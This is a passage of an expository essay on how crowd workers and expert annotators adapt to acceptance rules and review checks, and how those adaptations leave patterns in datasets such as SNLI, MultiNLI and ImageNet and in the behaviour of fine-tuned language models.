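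Higher pay doesn't correct this. If pay rises in proportion to the score and contributors choose how long to work, a higher rate increases both h and v but leaves h/v at k². Better checking would change the ratio, and so would a contributor who cares about the answer for its own sake. With k at 0.5, someone who gives the true value as much weight as the score spends nearly 22 minutes of the hour on hidden features instead of 12. But that contributor has to know what the developer values, which Katya could only guess.

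### Checking for effort

Improving the checks is hard, at least for preference data. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who judges a share η of the comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The company wants η to be high but can't observe it. Anchor items are of limited use, because many pairs of answers have no agreed winner.

The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the two agree. If a careful rater would pick the first answer with probability p, and the expert would pick it with probability q, they agree with probability

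1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

On pairs where p and q are both 0.7, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 58 per cent of the time, and a rater who flips a coin for every fifth pair agrees 56.4 per cent of the time. The expert would have to label about 10,000 such pairs to tell the two raters apart with a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction. On clearer pairs, where p and q are both 0.95, about 190 would be enough.

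Liu and colleagues also calculated a best case, in which the checker knows the true probabilities, for four real preference datasets. On three of them, bringing the errors down to a reasonable level still took 100 to 500 checks per rater. They consider this impractical for someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, since a company that can afford so many expert checks could have the experts do the labelling.

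They propose instead to show raters some pairs twice and check whether their choices match. This needs no expert and works even when raters legitimately disagree. But they model a careless rater as guessing at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer would match every time while spending only a few seconds on each pair. Paying for consistency may therefore encourage raters to adopt simple rules, which do more harm than random guesses because a reward model can learn them.

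The form of the contract also matters. Liu and colleagues measured how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it could observe quality perfectly. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n if pay rises steadily with measured quality, but only to 1/√(n log n) if pay has just two levels. Quadrupling the checks therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter in the first case and to slightly under half in the second. Paying for each accepted item resembles the steady scheme, provided that someone checks every item or a fair sample. Dismissing everyone below a pass mark is a two-level scheme. Both results concern how carefully people work, not which parts of the work they take care over.

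People with nothing to gain from acceptance have no reason to adapt in this way. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) point out that these users have no incentive to judge consistently, so the main risk is careless clicking. Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with models of different strength and keeping the data from users who favour the stronger model often enough. This avoids contributor adaptation but still selects whose preferences are kept, because the filter cannot distinguish a user who reads carefully and prefers the weaker model's style from one who clicks at random.

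### Waiting out the timer

On Mechanical Turk, contributors have a strong incentive to pass review. Requesters, who post the tasks, can reject work without paying for it. Each rejection lowers the contributor's approval rate, and many requesters admit only contributors with a very high rate. Some researchers recommend a minimum of 99 per cent.

A threshold like that is hardest on new workers. A worker can have one rejection in 100 tasks, or 100 in 10,000, without falling below 99 per cent. If requesters wrongly rejected one good task in 200 at random, about 9 per cent of workers who did every task well would be below 99 per cent after their first 100 tasks, and almost none would be after 10,000. New workers therefore have the most reason to be cautious, and they also have the least experience of what each requester wants.

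Huang and colleagues received 207 responses to their survey and dropped 59 as spam or incomplete, leaving 148, though the published percentages fit about 152. When asked about tasks with a minimum response time, 41.5 per cent of respondents said they spend the extra time on other things. On Reddit, one worker described making lunch and checking text messages before submitting a survey with a warning that "speeders" would be rejected. Another 22.4 per cent of respondents said that a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast.

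Requesters impose minimum completion times because a slow answer is more likely to be thoughtful. Once workers know about the rule, this is no longer a safe assumption. The timer may also hide hasty work, because a worker can answer quickly and wait before submitting.

Workers also judge requesters. For 40.1 per cent of respondents, a requester's approval rate affects how much effort they put in, and for 36.2 per cent it affects whether they start the task. A requester who rejects a lot of work may therefore change who does the tasks as well as how they work. Respondents complained especially about unexplained rejections, from which even a willing worker can learn very little.

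Some workers also answer questions about themselves untruthfully, with 52.0 per cent of respondents doing so when asked their age and 41.5 per cent when asked their gender. Privacy was the main reason they gave, but 17.1 per cent said they would lie if they feared an answer would be used against them. A developer who wants raters to represent a community may therefore recruit a sample that matches it only in the demographics the raters report.

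The survey is good evidence that these habits exist but weaker evidence of how common they are. All respondents were in the United States and had an approval rate of at least 97 per cent, so the survey missed workers who had failed to satisfy requesters. Self-reports can also be unreliable. Earlier research put the median wage on the platform at 1.77 dollars an hour, yet 70.4 per cent of respondents said they earned more there than they would elsewhere. The 41.5 per cent is also a share of workers, and the share of answers they gave without extra thought could be much smaller or larger.

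### Learning, complying and cheating

Some contributors comply strategically, obeying a rule while defeating its purpose, like the worker who eats lunch until the timer runs out. Others adapt because they have come to share the reviewer's standard, and still others cheat.

The contributor who switched from three detailed party ideas to five thin ones could have done so for any of these reasons. The rejection may have convinced them that "a handful" means five. They may still think three good ideas are better but want to be paid. Or they may have had a chatbot write the list, against the project's rules. The accepted answer could be identical in each case, and a model trained on it would learn the same thing.

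Contributors' motives affect how they respond when the company tries to fix the problem. If the company explains that it wants useful answers and doesn't care about the number, the sincere contributor will probably go back to three. The strategic one will wait to see what reviewers accept, and the one who uses a chatbot will change the prompt.

Sincere learning is probably the most common of the three among full-time annotators, whose employers train them in a client's categories. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India, along with 10 managers who coordinate annotation work and 12 engineers who use labelled data. Most of the annotators labelled images and video for self-driving vehicles, for example by drawing boxes around objects. *Whose AI Dream?* concludes that the "interests, priorities and values of others above their station" dictate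 what annotators do. It also argues that uniform labels ignore differences in meaning and culture.

Suppose a client's list of vehicles offers only "car", "truck" and "motorcycle", and a street scene contains an auto-rickshaw. An annotator in India knows what it is, but has to learn which of the three labels reviewers will accept. After a few corrections, the annotator chooses that label automatically and the reviewers agree with it. Their high agreement shows only that the team has learned the convention, which may still be a bad one for a car that has to predict how an auto-rickshaw will move. This can happen without anyone cheating or being careless, and copying the examples in the instructions can have a similar effect.

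The annotators also worked under several layers of checks and what Wang and colleagues call an "ever-increasing target rate". When annotators finished their daily tasks, the company raised the target. Economists call this a ratchet effect, and it gives people a reason to hide how fast they can work. The rising target also takes away time that a conscientious annotator might spend on a difficult image. Their contracts lasted 12 to 18 months on average, so few could safely ignore the target.

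These interviews took place in 2020 and 2021, and recruitment agencies found the participants. The interviews are a good source on how the work feels and how companies organise it, but they can't measure how many labels the pressure changed.

### Experts against the clock

By 2026, AI developers were also buying data from lawyers, scientists and screenwriters, some of whom write the rubrics for judging models. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people who also have full-time jobs. Contributors with no other income have more reason to comply with a standard they think is wrong than those who have another income and can quit.

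Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers across the industry. Nearly all said that demands grew while time limits and pay shrank. On Mercor projects, a program called Insightful tracked contributors' working time, and the company could dock their pay for minutes that the program classed as unproductive. Chris, a television producer, sometimes saw colleagues admit on the company's chat that they had gone over the target time on a hard task, and the next day those colleagues were gone. Chris began to switch the program off while reading instructions and to finish slow tasks unpaid.

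Unpaid work like this may well have improved the answers, since it gave contributors more time, but it also made the company's records inaccurate. If a task takes five hours and contributors log only three and a half, the target looks realistic, and the company may set the next one even lower. Contributors who stay within the limit by doing less will then look slow or careless by comparison, although they are the only ones reporting their hours accurately.

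One retail expert's job was to write requests that an AI model would fail. The target time per task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. If satisfying the reviewer's checklist took three hours, the time left for everything else, such as finding out whether a real shop manager would ever make the request, would have fallen from five hours to half an hour. The data can therefore become more narrowly fitted to the checklist even if reviewers don't change their criteria.

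Speed also matters when contributors compete for tasks. Katya's managers would announce that new work was coming, and hundreds of people would rush to complete as much as they could before it ran out. A Mechanical Turk worker whom Huang and colleagues surveyed described the same rush for very high-paying tasks. Generous pay may therefore make contributors hurry more if the company releases tasks first come, first served.

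Contributors can adapt only to criteria they can identify. Several professionals complained to Dzieza about contradictory instructions, and the Communications Workers of America similarly reported unclear metrics. Someone who asked for guidance at Mercor reportedly received a picture of a dog with the words "Use your judgment". On a platform run by Surge AI, another data company, people often learn of their dismissal when they log in and find no tasks. A divinity graduate who lost work this way wondered whether the reason was poor quality or too many hours, and never found out. Colleagues who see such a dismissal must also guess the cause, so they may start avoiding something no reviewer objected to.

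The developers may not know what they want either. According to people in the industry, a developer typically buys a batch of data, pauses the project to see how the data affects its model, and then asks for something slightly different. A contributor who has learned the old standard may then fail under the new one. If the new instructions also make each task slower, the vendor's cost estimate is too low, so the vendor cuts pay or pushes people to work faster.

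Mercor told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Dzieza's article may overrepresent unhappy contributors, although it includes a playwright who earned $10,000 a month. Its accounts of workers hiding hours are credible because the workers were admitting to something that could get them dismissed, but these accounts don't show how common the practice is.

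### Passing AI work off as human

The retail expert eventually turned off the tracking program and asked two chatbots how to write a request that they couldn't answer, which saved time. The expert then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, to make it sound more human, solely to pass review.

Contributors were already using AI in 2023. A study that year by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, cited by Huang and colleagues, estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for one summarising task. That task was easy to hand over to a model, so the figure may not hold for other work. In September 2026, a contractor on OpenAI projects told Cox that they saw people use AI "all the time" and that it was the surest way to lose the job. Another admitted using it and shared an apparent termination letter citing problems with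 the "authenticity" of the work. These are a few anonymous accounts from projects with thousands of people, so they don't show how common the practice is. But Mercor confirms that it happens. The company told Cox that it removes anyone it catches, and Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a Mercor spokeswoman said some contractors had used AI to rate the outputs of AI models.

The harm from workers submitting a chatbot's answers depends on why the company wanted a person. A chatbot may do well if the company only needs correct labels, since Huang and colleagues note that ChatGPT outperforms human workers on some annotation tasks. But if the company wants to know what lawyers or teenagers think, a chatbot's answer is worthless even if it sounds plausible. AI ratings can also be circular, because a reward model trained on them learns one model's preferences and passes them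 on to another, even though the data is labeled human feedback.

The review relies on impressions. The document that Cox obtained forbids reviewers to use AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and bans tools such as Grammarly. Reviewers are supposed to judge the overall pattern of a contributor's work. In chat channels, people post examples and ask colleagues whether AI wrote them. One contractor said the answer is usually yes, but colleagues' agreement doesn't establish who wrote the text.

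Such judgements become much less reliable when contributors disguise AI text. Suppose 20 of every 100 submissions are AI-written, and reviewers spot half of these but wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the human-written ones. They reject 14 submissions, four of them human-written, and about 12 per cent of the accepted data is AI-written. If contributors disguise AI text so well that reviewers spot only a tenth of it, reviewers reject six submissions, four of them human-written, and the AI share of the accepted data rises to about 19 per cent. Because rejections have fallen, a manager who counts them may wrongly conclude that contributors are using AI less.

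Honest contributors also have a reason to adapt. If dashes and fast work make reviewers suspicious, a careful writer may drop the dashes and wait before submitting. Keeping the signs secret at least makes cheating harder. The case for explaining a rejection is much stronger for ordinary mistakes, because a contributor who learns to avoid a real mistake improves the data.

### From contributors to the trained model

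These surveys and reports mostly cover the contributor and don't follow an altered answer through review and into a trained model. Many contributors don't know who the customer is, and their contracts forbid them to reveal it if they find out. Developers would also struggle to trace the effect. Liu and colleagues point out that developers pool each person's labels with those of many others, and often with AI-generated data, so a model's performance gives little information about any one contributor.

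There is better evidence that bad labels in general harm models. Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and others in which models trained on noisier preference data did worse at summarising and dialogue. But noise is a poor proxy for adaptation, because contributors who adapt tend to make the same change.

One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst, but doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters. The doubt is reasonable. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 75 per cent of the time, which under the Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward 1.10 higher than B's. If one rater in 20 always picks B instead, A still wins 71 per cent of comparisons and its lead falls to 0.91, so the reward model ranks the answers in the same order but by a smaller margin.

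Suppose instead that 40 per cent of the raters have found that picking the longer answer is quick and rarely gets them into trouble. If B is longer, A now wins only 45 per cent of comparisons, and the reward model ranks B above A. These raters mean no harm and would all pass a consistency check.

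## Labelled datasets and the rules by which labels were accepted

When many contributors meet a requirement in the same way, they leave a pattern in the dataset that researchers can still measure years later. Its cause is harder to establish, and may be the task itself, a few prolific contributors, the instructions, or the check used to decide which items to keep.

### Guessing the label from half the input

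Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For SNLI, a 2015 dataset of such pairs, online workers read a photo caption, called the premise, and wrote three sentences, called hypotheses: one definitely true given the caption (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely untrue (contradiction). A later dataset, MultiNLI, used the same method with more varied premises.

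A hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal its label, since the same sentence can follow from one caption and contradict another. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67 per cent of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with a baseline of 34 per cent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 54 and 52 per cent, against a baseline of 35.

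The clues came from shortcuts the writers took. Contradictions often contained "nobody", "no" or "never". Entailed hypotheses replaced a specific word such as "dog" with a more general one such as "animal", and neutral ones added a purpose or a cause. Length was another clue, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral. The guidelines probably encouraged some of these habits. Their sample premise was "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis, and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment.

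Each of these hypotheses can be correct, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time has no reason to reject any. Gururangan and colleagues tested three leading models, and the best scored 93 per cent on the examples that the simple classifier had got right and 73 per cent on the others. The lower score is still far above chance, so the model had learned more than the clues. The clues are also hard to remove afterwards. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and become a new clue.

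SNLI is still in use, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found the same negative words marking contradiction in it. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) tested hypotheses written by language models. Two classifiers trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 82 and 88 per cent on GPT-4's hypotheses, but 64 and 72 per cent on SNLI's own. GPT-4 has no pay to lose, so fear of rejection can't directly explain the clues in its hypotheses. It may have learned these habits from human writing. Or perhaps any writer asked for a contradiction will use words like "nobody", in which case the problem is asking for sentences to fit a label.

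*SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, offers limited evidence that such clues are avoidable. Two 27-billion-parameter models scored 77 to 88 per cent on full pairs but only 21 to 29 per cent on hypotheses alone, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The low scores may only reflect a tendency to answer "neutral" when there is no premise. The scores are F1, which is usually averaged over the labels, and on balanced data a model that always answered "neutral" without a premise would score 17 per cent, however many clues the hypotheses contained. The evidence would be stronger if a classifier trained on *SEA-NLI*'s own hypotheses also did no better than guessing.

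### Patterns copied from the instructions

Gururangan and colleagues could only suggest that an example in the guidelines had influenced workers. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied this effect, which they call instruction bias, in 14 language datasets, most of them for question answering. They looked for repeated sequences of at least two words in the examples in each dataset's instructions, merged similar ones and kept the most frequent as the pattern. All three examples for event durations in MC-TACO, a dataset about time, began with "how long did", so the pattern became "how long" plus an auxiliary verb. They then searched the finished datasets for each pattern.

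On average, the pattern covered 73 per cent of the instruction examples and about 60 per cent of the collected items. In QASC, a set of science questions, "What is" opened 57 per cent of the instruction examples and 48 per cent of the questions. In five datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' items than in the instruction examples.

| Dataset | Typical pattern | Instruction examples | Training items |
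|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | "How do", "How can" | 67% | 44% |
| ClariQ | "Are you", "Would you" | 72% | 85% |
| Quoref | "What is the name" | 36% | 57% |
| ROPES | "Which is" | 43% | 74% |
| MultiRC | "What is" | 14% | 38% |

Some of this would probably have happened anyway. MultiRC's instructions had seven examples, so 14 per cent represents a single question, and English questions very often begin with "What is". In ROPES, the pattern appears in 74 per cent of the training questions but only 21 per cent of the test questions, so something besides the instructions must have affected how often people used it.

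Parmar and colleagues argue that the tasks alone don't explain the patterns. A question about duration could begin "For how much time", yet 88 per cent of those in MC-TACO begin "how long". QASC and HotpotQA both require reasoning from several facts, but their dominant patterns differ, and each dataset's pattern matches its own instructions.

They also had ten graduate students in language processing write questions from the MC-TACO and Quoref instructions, with and without the examples. The share of MC-TACO questions that used "how long" fell from 68 per cent with the examples to 38 per cent without them, and the share of Quoref questions that asked for a name fell from 32 to 8 per cent. The students' wording also varied more without the examples, with 10 distinct patterns instead of 4 for MC-TACO and 9 instead of 5 for Quoref.

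The 38 per cent is a rough estimate of how often the task alone leads people to write "how long", and the examples added another 30 points. The experiment is small, and students may not write as paid workers do. The patterns were more common in the real datasets, at 88 per cent for MC-TACO and nearly 60 for Quoref. Pay and review may explain the difference, but so may many other things. An example is often the best guide a worker has to what the requester will accept. But Parmar and colleagues had no records of rejected questions, so they couldn't tell whether workers copied the examples to pass review or because they couldn't think of anything else.

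To measure the effect on models, the researchers trained several using only the questions that fitted the pattern. On DROP, a dataset of numerical questions, the model scored 76 out of 100 on test questions with the pattern and 32 on the rest. When they trained it on the whole dataset, it scored 76 and 79. The questions without the pattern were therefore no harder, and the model had failed on them because it had seen none in training. On Quoref, the smaller version of the T5 language model still scored 87 on questions with the pattern and 73 on the rest after training on the whole dataset, so the questions without the pattern may be harder, or still too rare in the training data.

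After full training, the average gap across seven datasets was four points for the smaller models and between one and two for the larger T5. Parmar and colleagues conclude that large models are less sensitive to the pattern. Their results for another model, BART, don't support this, since the average gap was about five points at both sizes. All these models have fewer than a billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current models.

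### Different rules for the same items

In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) gave workers the same task and items under different rules. The workers saw a film review with its correct label, positive or negative, and marked the words that supported the label. Researchers use such markings to judge methods for explaining a model's decisions.

Workers told to mark the "parts" that support the label marked 32 per cent of the words. With examples that highlighted whole phrases, they marked 45 per cent. Under a more precise rule, to mark a word only if removing it would lower their confidence in the label, they marked 21 per cent and agreed with one another most. Examples did not improve agreement. On a set of common-sense questions, workers given the same three instructions marked 30, 38 and 20 per cent of the words, but most of the findings about agreement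 did not hold. The items and labels within each dataset stayed the same, so the task can't explain why workers marked more or fewer words under different instructions.

The rules also changed which explanation method looked best. Under the word-removal rule, integrated gradients matched human judgments more closely than the other four methods did, but with the phrase examples it fell behind two of them. A developer's choice of method based on this test would therefore depend partly on the instructions.

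Chiang and Lee's one firm acceptance rule was to reject any submission with no words marked. On the common-sense questions, about 17 per cent of submissions from workers with approval rates above 80 per cent broke this rule, compared with 1.7 per cent from workers with rates above 95 per cent. But at every approval level, some workers marked only the first word, often a word like "the", or chose words apparently at random. The rule didn't catch workers who had read the instructions but did the minimum, only those who hadn't read them. Chiang and Lee therefore picked reliable workers by hand for the comparison of instructions.

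### Contributors absent from training

A pattern in a dataset may also come from one person. Dataset makers often screen many workers and then have a few of them write most of the examples, so the screening also determines whose habits shape the dataset. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied this in MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. One person wrote 24 per cent of the examples in OpenBookQA.

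They first gave BERT, a language model, the identity of each example's writer. Accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent on OpenBookQA and by less than two percentage points on the other two datasets, and the gain on CommonsenseQA could easily be due to chance. BERT could often identify the most prolific writers from the text alone, especially in CommonsenseQA.

Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on questions by people whose work was not in its training data, and compared its accuracy with its score on a random test set of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for all five groups of new writers. The largest drop was measured on only about 44 questions, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in every group. On the other datasets, accuracy fell for only about half the groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MultiNLI.

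Some people may simply write harder examples. To test this, Geva and colleagues moved 10 to 30 per cent of a prolific writer's examples into the training set, which shouldn't help much if the examples were just hard. On the two question-answering datasets, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so BERT had needed to learn the writer's habits. On MultiNLI, accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the differences there were mostly due to difficulty.

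These drops are much larger than the drop of under three points that OpenAI found when it tested its reward models on unfamiliar contractors. Writing a question probably leaves more room for personal habits than choosing between two answers.

### How ImageNet workers accepted labels

ImageNet, for years the standard test of image recognition, shows the effect of a review question more directly. Its makers searched the web for the names of 1,000 classes, such as "whippet", so the search term set each image's label before anyone saw it. Mechanical Turk workers then read a description of one class and selected every image in a grid that contained the object, regardless of what else was in the picture. An image entered the dataset if a convincing majority of workers selected it.

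The workers were thus reviewing a label that a search engine had proposed, without seeing the alternatives. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues repeated the procedure on 10,000 images, using other plausible labels as well as the official one. For nearly 40 per cent of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one. A worker who doesn't know that ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier will accept the wrong breed, because the picture does show a terrier.

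When Tsipras and colleagues instead asked workers to choose among several labels, far fewer labels remained for each main object. Part of this drop was inevitable because each worker could now choose only one label per object, but workers could still have split their votes among many labels, and mostly they did not. The confusion between labels therefore came partly from the original question, "does this image contain X?", which led workers to accept most of the search engine's plausible mistakes.

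### The dispute over selection frequency

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's collection process to see how existing models would do on new images. They showed each grid of 48 images to at least ten workers and recorded every image's selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it. They then built three test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed mislabelled images by hand.

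| How they chose images | Average selection frequency | Average change in model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images' frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A stricter acceptance rule raised accuracy by 14 points without any change to the models, and their ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues attributed the 11.8-point drop mainly to slightly harder images, although they had tried to match the original images.

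Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, replied that the matching itself had made the new images harder. They compare it to sorting rigged coins, which always land heads, from fair ones by flipping each coin ten times. About one fair coin in 1,024 will land heads every time and appear to match the rigged ones, but on its next ten flips it will probably land heads about five times. Similarly, some candidate images reached the required selection frequency by luck.

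They also give a simple mathematical model. Suppose the true selection frequencies of the candidates follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) with parameters α and β, and those of the original images follow one with α + 1 and β. If n workers judge each image, the matched set is a mixture in which a share

n / (n + α + β)

has the original images' distribution and the rest has that of the unfiltered candidates. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29 per cent of the new set is no better than if nobody had filtered it. With 40 workers, the share falls to 9 per cent.

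Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the original images and 80.7 per cent for the supposedly matched ones. After they corrected for this difference and the remaining noise, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. Their reply explains most of the drop but also confirms that accuracy depends heavily on how readily people accept an image.

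In the earlier study, the average acceptance rate for the original images had been only 71 per cent. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the rate was higher in their study because they paid reviewers more and required them to have a 95 per cent approval rate. If so, the acceptance rate for much the same images rose by 14 points because different people reviewed them.

They suggest that a change in workers' standards may explain some of the remaining 3.6 points. The original images had passed review by both ImageNet's first workers and the later ones, while the new images had passed only the later review. Nobody recorded the first workers' standards in enough detail to test this.

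### Models fitted to the original labels

These studies changed the test images. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) kept the images and collected new labels. Several models proposed labels for each image, and five people judged whether each proposed label was present, so an image could now have several correct labels. Among the weaker half of the models compared, each extra point of accuracy on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with 0.51 among the stronger half. Gains naturally shrink somewhat as scores approach their maximum, so this difference alone doesn't prove that models were learning the quirks of the old labels.

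A second test used images with more than one correct label. Most images labelled "desktop computer", for example, also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official label about 30 per cent of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71 per cent of the time. Beyer and colleagues conclude that such models exploited biases in the labelling procedure. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because a model could also beat it by naming the most prominent object.

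Tsipras and colleagues found evidence against that explanation. In 650 of their 2,156 images with several objects, most people chose a main object other than the official label. Models still predicted the official label for these images much more often than random choice would, because they had learned which object the search term was likely to have named. For example, they predicted "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, where people saw mainly a military uniform.

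Longer training could make this worse. When Beyer and colleagues trained a standard network ten times as long on the original labels, its accuracy on those labels hardly changed, but its accuracy on the new labels fell from 82.5 to 81.6 per cent. They then removed the training images whose labels did not match another model's predictions, about a tenth of the total, and let the network give several labels per image. With the same long training, it reached 84.1 per cent on the new labels.

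In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images using trained annotators. They found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images needed more than one label. When scored against the new labels, models trained on ImageNet's labels gained at most 1.2 points of accuracy, while general-purpose models that read both text and images gained 5 to 6. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) used an earlier stage of the relabelling and found that the gap between the best general-purpose models and the ImageNet-trained ones almost halved. The general-purpose models did better on images where the old and new labels disagreed.

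One would expect this if the ImageNet-trained models had learned the old procedure along with the objects. But the annotators could see other models' predictions as they worked, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions may have influenced them. In the earlier stage, annotators adopted or added GPT-4o's answer in about half of the disputed cases they reviewed. Some of the general-purpose models' gain may therefore come from labels that a similar model suggested.

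Volkov and colleagues also had to change their acceptance rule partway through. They first asked annotators to label every visible object, but the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked, so they switched to objects that stand out when a person first sees the image. This change could turn a correct answer into a wrong one, for example when a model names a barely visible sock in a photograph of a fountain.

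## Demonstration data and the examples that pass review

Because models imitate demonstrations, a flaw that gets past a reviewer can turn up directly in a model's behaviour. Suppose a contributor answers the question "Who designed this library?" with the right name and three confident sentences about the building. The model may learn the architect's name. It may also learn to write confidently about everything, or to name an architect for any building a user mentions, including buildings it knows nothing about. A reviewer can check the name and the style, but not whether the answer teaches the model to guess, because that depends on what the model already knew, which the reviewer can't see.

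### Copying ChatGPT's style

In 2023 many developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported results close to ChatGPT's. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, mainly on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 per cent of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

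The models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, the base model used a list in 13 per cent of the cases where ChatGPT used one. After training on 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words), it did so in 81 per cent, about as often as a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. The share of answers with an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57 to 98 per cent. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models also did not improve on tests of coding and general knowledge.

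The score may have fallen from 20 to 15 without the model forgetting any facts, because the test counts only exact matches with a short answer, and a model trained on conversations may give the right name inside a paragraph. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the test, its score rose to 27, though some of that gain may also come from the format. It is safer to conclude that broad imitation greatly improved the models' style and added little or nothing to their knowledge.

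The study shows what people miss when they judge text without checking it, though it isn't an experiment on review, because these crowd workers judged finished models and had no say in the training data. In one example, a model answered a technical question with ChatGPT's usual overview, list and summary, but nearly everything in the answer was wrong. A reviewer who also didn't check the content would accept that answer as a demonstration. Copying style can also be useful, since the imitation models picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text.

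### True answers that the model didn't know

Fact-checking would catch confident errors, but even a correct demonstration can make a model less accurate. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used short factual questions, such as where a place is, with answers from the public database Wikidata. Before fine-tuning Google's PaLM 2-S, they tested which questions it could already answer. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set recorded the model's top answer and 16 random samples. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown.

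They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of facts from different categories and tested it on other questions. They stopped training either early, when validation accuracy peaked, or after 50 passes through the data, by which time the model reproduced every training answer.

| Training facts | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, stopped early | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
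|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Top answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Only random samples ever right | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The last two columns cover only test facts that the model reliably knew before. After 50 passes over true but unfamiliar answers, it got almost half of those test facts wrong. A reviewer who looked up every training answer would have had no reason to reject any.

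The harm came late because the model learned unfamiliar facts slowly. For training sets that mixed known and unknown facts, Gekhman and colleagues found that test accuracy, in per cent, was roughly

36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned to reproduce. Take a set that is half known and half unknown. When the model has learned 90 per cent of the known facts and 20 per cent of the unknown ones, the formula gives 39.4 per cent. When it has learned everything, accuracy is 36.4 per cent. With early stopping, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference, but with long training it helped considerably. InstructGPT's 16 passes were more than the 5 to 10 at which accuracy peaked here, though the number that does harm will vary with the model and the data.

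The best facts to train on were those that the model sometimes got right, not those it got right most reliably. A good acceptance criterion would therefore depend on the model, and a demonstration that suits one model could harm another. Expert contributors may make this problem worse, because they know more facts that the model hasn't learned.

The experiment used one model and answers of a few words, and it counted any wrong answer as a sign of hallucination, so the size of the effect in long chatbot answers is uncertain. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes a study which found that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions the way their training data answered unfamiliar questions. If those demonstrations confidently give a name, the model will tend to give one too. A developer could instead supply demonstrations that say "I don't know"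 wherever the model lacks the fact, but a reviewer who can find the answer in ten seconds will probably reject them as unhelpful.

### The right action and the reasons for it

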